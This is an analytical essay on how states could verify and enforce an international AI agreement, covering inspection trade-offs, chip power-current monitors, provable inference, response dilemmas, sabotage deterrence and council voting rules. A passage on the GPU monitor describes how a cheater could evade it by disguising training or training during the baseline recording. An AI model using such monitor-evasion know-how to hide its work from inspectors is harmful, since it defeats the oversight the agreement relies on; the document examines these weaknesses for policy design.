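Outside observers cannot see what work a data center's chips are doing, so inspectors need access. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance also exposes other secrets. In their model, one state could arm in secret and a second monitors it. The first state complies only if

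δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ δ × λ × *G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that secret work succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring reveals it. *S* is what the two states together save by having an agreement (in this formula only; elsewhere it is the leader's reserve). *G* is what the cheater gains by succeeding instead of being punished, *k* is the cost of trying, and δ is again the discount factor. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

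Suppose *S* is 2, *G* is 10, *k* is 0.1 and δ is 0.95. If secret work has a 10 percent chance of success per period, monitoring has to catch it 39 percent of the time. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, the requirement rises to 93 percent. Faster AI research could raise the requirement by making secret work more likely to succeed.

The model also has an upper limit on openness, beyond which the monitoring state would learn so much that it would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement, so the inspected state will not open up that far. If the upper limit were 60 percent, only the first agreement would be possible.

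Coe and Vaynman show that two states could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed only whether each was complying, even if one could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. Perfect monitoring would leave neither state worse off than it would be without an agreement. This is less reassuring for an AI leader that has halted development, because it makes no progress while it prepares its response, whereas without an agreement it would have kept advancing.

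Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

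A second case shows that it matters who learns a secret. Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and in the early 1930s it resisted inspections of its forces partly because France would have learned how weak they were. A British minister called this weakness the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States worried that inspections would reveal its defenses in the Philippines to Japan.

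Coe and Vaynman do not model several inspecting states, but their argument can be extended to them. A state that faces five inspectors has to limit them all to what it would show the most dangerous one, or negotiate a different level of access with each. If each of the five governments has an independent 10 percent chance of misusing or losing what it learns, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. States with the greatest need to monitor each other will usually also have the most to hide.

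A leaked AI secret can move a rival ahead by months. Suppose stricter mutual inspection cuts the time to detect A's project from 8 months to 6. At a closing speed of 0.5, that preserves 1 month of the leader's lead. But if A's inspectors learn methods in the leader's data centers that move A ahead by more than a month, the leader is worse off. If B's inspectors learn the same methods, the leak reduces a margin of 3 months instead of 9.

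### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring can leave less room for agreement, because AI can extract a great deal from records that look harmless. The timing of compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages may reveal how reliable a country's chips are. A government also has to consider what future AI systems could extract from data that inspectors store today, so it restricts what inspectors may collect. This leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement on the other side use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying again.

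The Cold War test ban talks had such a dispute. A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley, drawing on Gallagher's history of the talks, describes how opponents of a ban assumed the conditions that made muffling easiest and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard muffling would be, and both sides had technical arguments.

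Better monitoring has sometimes made an arms agreement possible. Coe and Vaynman find that a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks later succeeded because satellites had made it possible to count missiles from above, without access to the inspected state. Daley's warning applies mainly to monitoring that depends on the inspected state's cooperation, and AI agreements would need a lot of that kind of monitoring.

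Daley analyzes an agreement between two states, though he says a real one would depend on others that host chips and cloud services. His article doesn't extend the argument to many parties, but the problem at each step seems to get worse as more join. Every state would have to assume that its data would reach whichever member had the best AI for analyzing it. Two inspecting states could also combine records that are harmless separately, such as a data center's power use and its chip inventory. With five governments to satisfy instead of two, the one with the most suspicious legislature would set the standard for proof.

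One advantage of having more members would be a wider choice of inspectors. A might admit a Swiss or Brazilian team to a building where it would never admit Americans.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Independent experts should test how much the system leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other data. If an agreement has many members, those tests should assume that some recipients will pool what they have.

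### Checks that reveal only compliance

The INF Treaty's negotiators found a way to check for a banned missile while revealing little else. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that the treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not give Soviet inspectors the same access to its own factories. It later proposed a sensor at one Soviet factory that would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

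AI has no comparable instrument for detecting whether a model is dangerous, but engineers have begun to build ones that detect what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used for most AI, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson trained a statistical model to recognize the current of a chip that was idle or running a finished model, and to flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of training, even when Kimpson used five different methods to disguise them. When the chip alternated between training and permitted work, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

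The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 chips each did the same, inspectors would face about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would have to look for patterns across many chips. A cheater could also train a model during the first recording, when the monitor learns what permitted work looks like. The monitor could then miss hidden training without showing any sign of a fault. Extra inspectors from several states could help by watching the first recording together, since one honest and competent witness might be enough to expose the trick.

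Cryptography offers a second kind of check. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that a given answer came from it. Anyone could check the proof, so adding inspectors need not mean sharing more secrets. But *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the proofs require 70 to 95 times as much computation as the answers themselves. Proving one answer in a thousand, chosen at random, would add only 7 to 10 percent to the computation. Even then, the proofs would show only where those answers came from, not whether other chips were training a new model.

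Both methods suit an agreement that lets data centers run approved models and bans all training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying entirely on that approach. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is harder, but it would let some training continue. Inspectors would probably also need to learn more about each training run, which is the information competing states would least like to share with one another.

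Harack and colleagues conclude that, with a serious effort, states could have tools to verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, thinks a pause agreed today, without those tools, would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new tools would allow the data centers to restart. None of these tools would find a secret data center, which is why the running example has an 8-month detection delay.

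### Who bears the cost of a response

Once a state has discovered cheating, somebody has to respond, and every member would prefer that somebody else did. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose stopping the cheater is worth *V* to each of *n* states, and a response by any one of them is enough but costs that state *K*. If all the states reason alike, each waits with a probability *w* at which acting and waiting are equally attractive:

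*V* − *K* = *V* × (1 − *w*ⁿ⁻¹).

So *w*ⁿ⁻¹ = *K*/*V*, where *w* is the chance that each of *n* states fails to act, *K* is the burden of responding and *V* is the benefit. The chance that nobody acts is *w*ⁿ, or (*K*/*V*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). If the burden is half the benefit, nobody acts 25 percent of the time with two states, 35 percent with three and 42 percent with five. In practice the leader often has the most to lose, so the others can wait for it to act and bear the burden.

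Some responses need several states to act together, which takes longer. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Japan and the Netherlands, which make many of the machines, put their own controls into effect about 9 and 11 months later, and Chinese companies stocked up in the meantime. If it took 11 months to respond to rival A's covert project, A would gain 9.5 months, more than the leader's margin. The trade threats that Salib proposes would face similar delays if they relied on other supplier countries, whose companies would lose sales.

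A slow response can cancel the benefit of extra observers. If two more states observe independently, the leader detects cheating 5.3 months sooner. But if those states also insist on helping decide how to respond, and the decision then takes 6 months longer, the leader is worse off than if it had been the only one watching A.

A cheater's allies may block a response altogether. In October 2017 a joint investigation by the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. Russia, Syria's ally, used its Security Council veto to end the investigation that November. The following June, members of the OPCW, where no state has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the organization's own staff assign blame. Investigators could again name a culprit, but the Security Council still did not punish Syria.

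Members can avoid some of this by agreeing on the response in advance. Daley suggests graduated consequences, beginning with tougher inspections or suspended access to each other's markets. An agreement could also name the state that acts first and oblige the others to share its costs. That would work best for small breaches, because no government can be sure that another will honor a promise to risk a war.

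### The threat of sabotage

A state could also respond alone by sabotaging the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that any great power would try to disable a rival's AI project that threatened its survival, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with missile strikes on data centers. Each power would know this and hold back. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and proposes that states make it more stable by telling each other in advance what would provoke an attack.

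In the one-rival rule, sabotage prepared in advance could cut the response time from months to weeks, which might be the only way to stop a near-peer within its limit. But it wouldn't shorten the detection delay, because the attacker must first know where the project is. The attacker also has to strike before the project's owners copy the finished model elsewhere. Even then, the effect may be brief. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

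When more than two powers compete, a cheater has more potential attackers to fear, which strengthens deterrence, but having more powers also adds risks. If only two powers can carry out such an attack, the victim knows who did it, whereas with five it has four suspects and may retaliate against the wrong one. A state that wanted two rivals to fight could sabotage one of them and let it blame the other. Mistaken attacks also become more likely. If each of five states has a 2 percent chance per year of attacking on bad evidence, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is almost 10 percent.

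Sabotage also stops only one project at a time. When only two powers compete, disabling the leading project puts the attacker ahead. But if E, F and the leader are nearly level and E sabotages the leader, F gains as much as E without risking retaliation. So each state has a reason to let another strike first, and whoever moves into the lead becomes the next target. The threat of sabotage is therefore more useful as a last resort to back an agreement than as a substitute for one.

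### Who inspects and who decides

Designs for an AI agreement differ in who collects the evidence and who acts on it. In MIRI's draft, the American-Chinese executive council decides how to act on the evidence, and each of the two powers also checks the other independently. Few states see the secrets under this design, but the council cannot punish either founding member, and everyone else has to trust both.

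Daley would give the evidence to a technical secretariat that the parties govern jointly. It would receive narrow reports on chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. With five states in the agreement, each would reveal its data to one body instead of to four other states. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the IAEA already inspects civilian nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese regulators, so there is a precedent for such a body working there. But a spy inside a joint body could learn every member's secrets at once, and governments would take that risk seriously because spies infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

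In the most open arrangement, every state checks every other. The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, let more than 30 countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and share the photographs, so small states without satellites could do their own checking. American critics complained that Russia used the flights to study American infrastructure, and the United States and Russia had both left the treaty by the end of 2021.

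The voting rule matters as much as the membership. Suppose five states judge whether a sixth has cheated. Each independently votes to respond 80 percent of the time if the sixth has cheated and 5 percent of the time if it has not.

| Votes needed | Chance of a response to real cheating | Same, if two of the five are allies of the cheater and always refuse | Chance of a response against an innocent state |
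|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | over 99% | 99% | 23% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 51% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0% | almost 0% |

If any member can impose punishment alone, the members will punish almost every cheat but also many innocent states. If all members must agree, one ally can protect the cheater. A majority rule does well at both punishing cheats and sparing innocent states, unless the cheater has several allies. The real figures for a majority would be worse, because five states that rely on the same intelligence will tend to make the same mistakes.

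It also matters whether inspections go ahead by default. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote against it within 12 hours. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has never entered into force, requires 30 of 51 council members to vote in favor. The first rule suits AI better because an undecided council doesn't add to the detection delay. A right to inspect still achieves little if governments are too cautious to use it, and as of 2025 no state had demanded a surprise inspection under the chemical weapons treaty.

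Under an AI agreement, a joint body could run the narrow checks at declared data centers and give every member the same yes-or-no answer. States would still use their own intelligence services to look for secret projects. A modest first response, such as a tougher inspection, could begin automatically unless most members objected, but individual governments would still decide whether to use force.

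### What two states could begin with, and how others could join

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published in November, considers what the United States and China could do together. Its Chinese and Western authors want governments to turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Embedded evaluators, cryptographic proofs and power sensors, respectively, are probably fair examples. They caution that the methods vary in maturity, and they pay particular attention to research that both sides could trust.

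The planned hotline for AI incidents would give the US and Chinese governments some practice at reporting to each other. It is meant for incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). It would not reveal a covert project, because each side would choose what to report.

Joint experiments would go further. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Though still rivals, the two countries learned which instruments worked and what sensitive information they revealed. Chinese and American engineers could do the same with a sensor like Kimpson's. Each side would try to fool the other's version,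 using chips that hold nothing secret.

Other states could join at this technical stage, before anyone has to decide on votes or vetoes. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, while countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity for verification together. Similarly, scientists from many countries spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the designers of the test ban treaty built its monitoring system on their work. That system now sends every member the same data, and each draws its own conclusions. Daley warns that two decades is too long for AI and proposes short rounds of testing that states can revise as they go.

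The order in which states join should depend on how close their AI capabilities are to the leader's and what cheating they could help detect. Near-peers like E and F would have to join on the first day. Countries in the chip supply chain would have to join soon after, because their records could expose missing chips. Rival C could wait a year or two.
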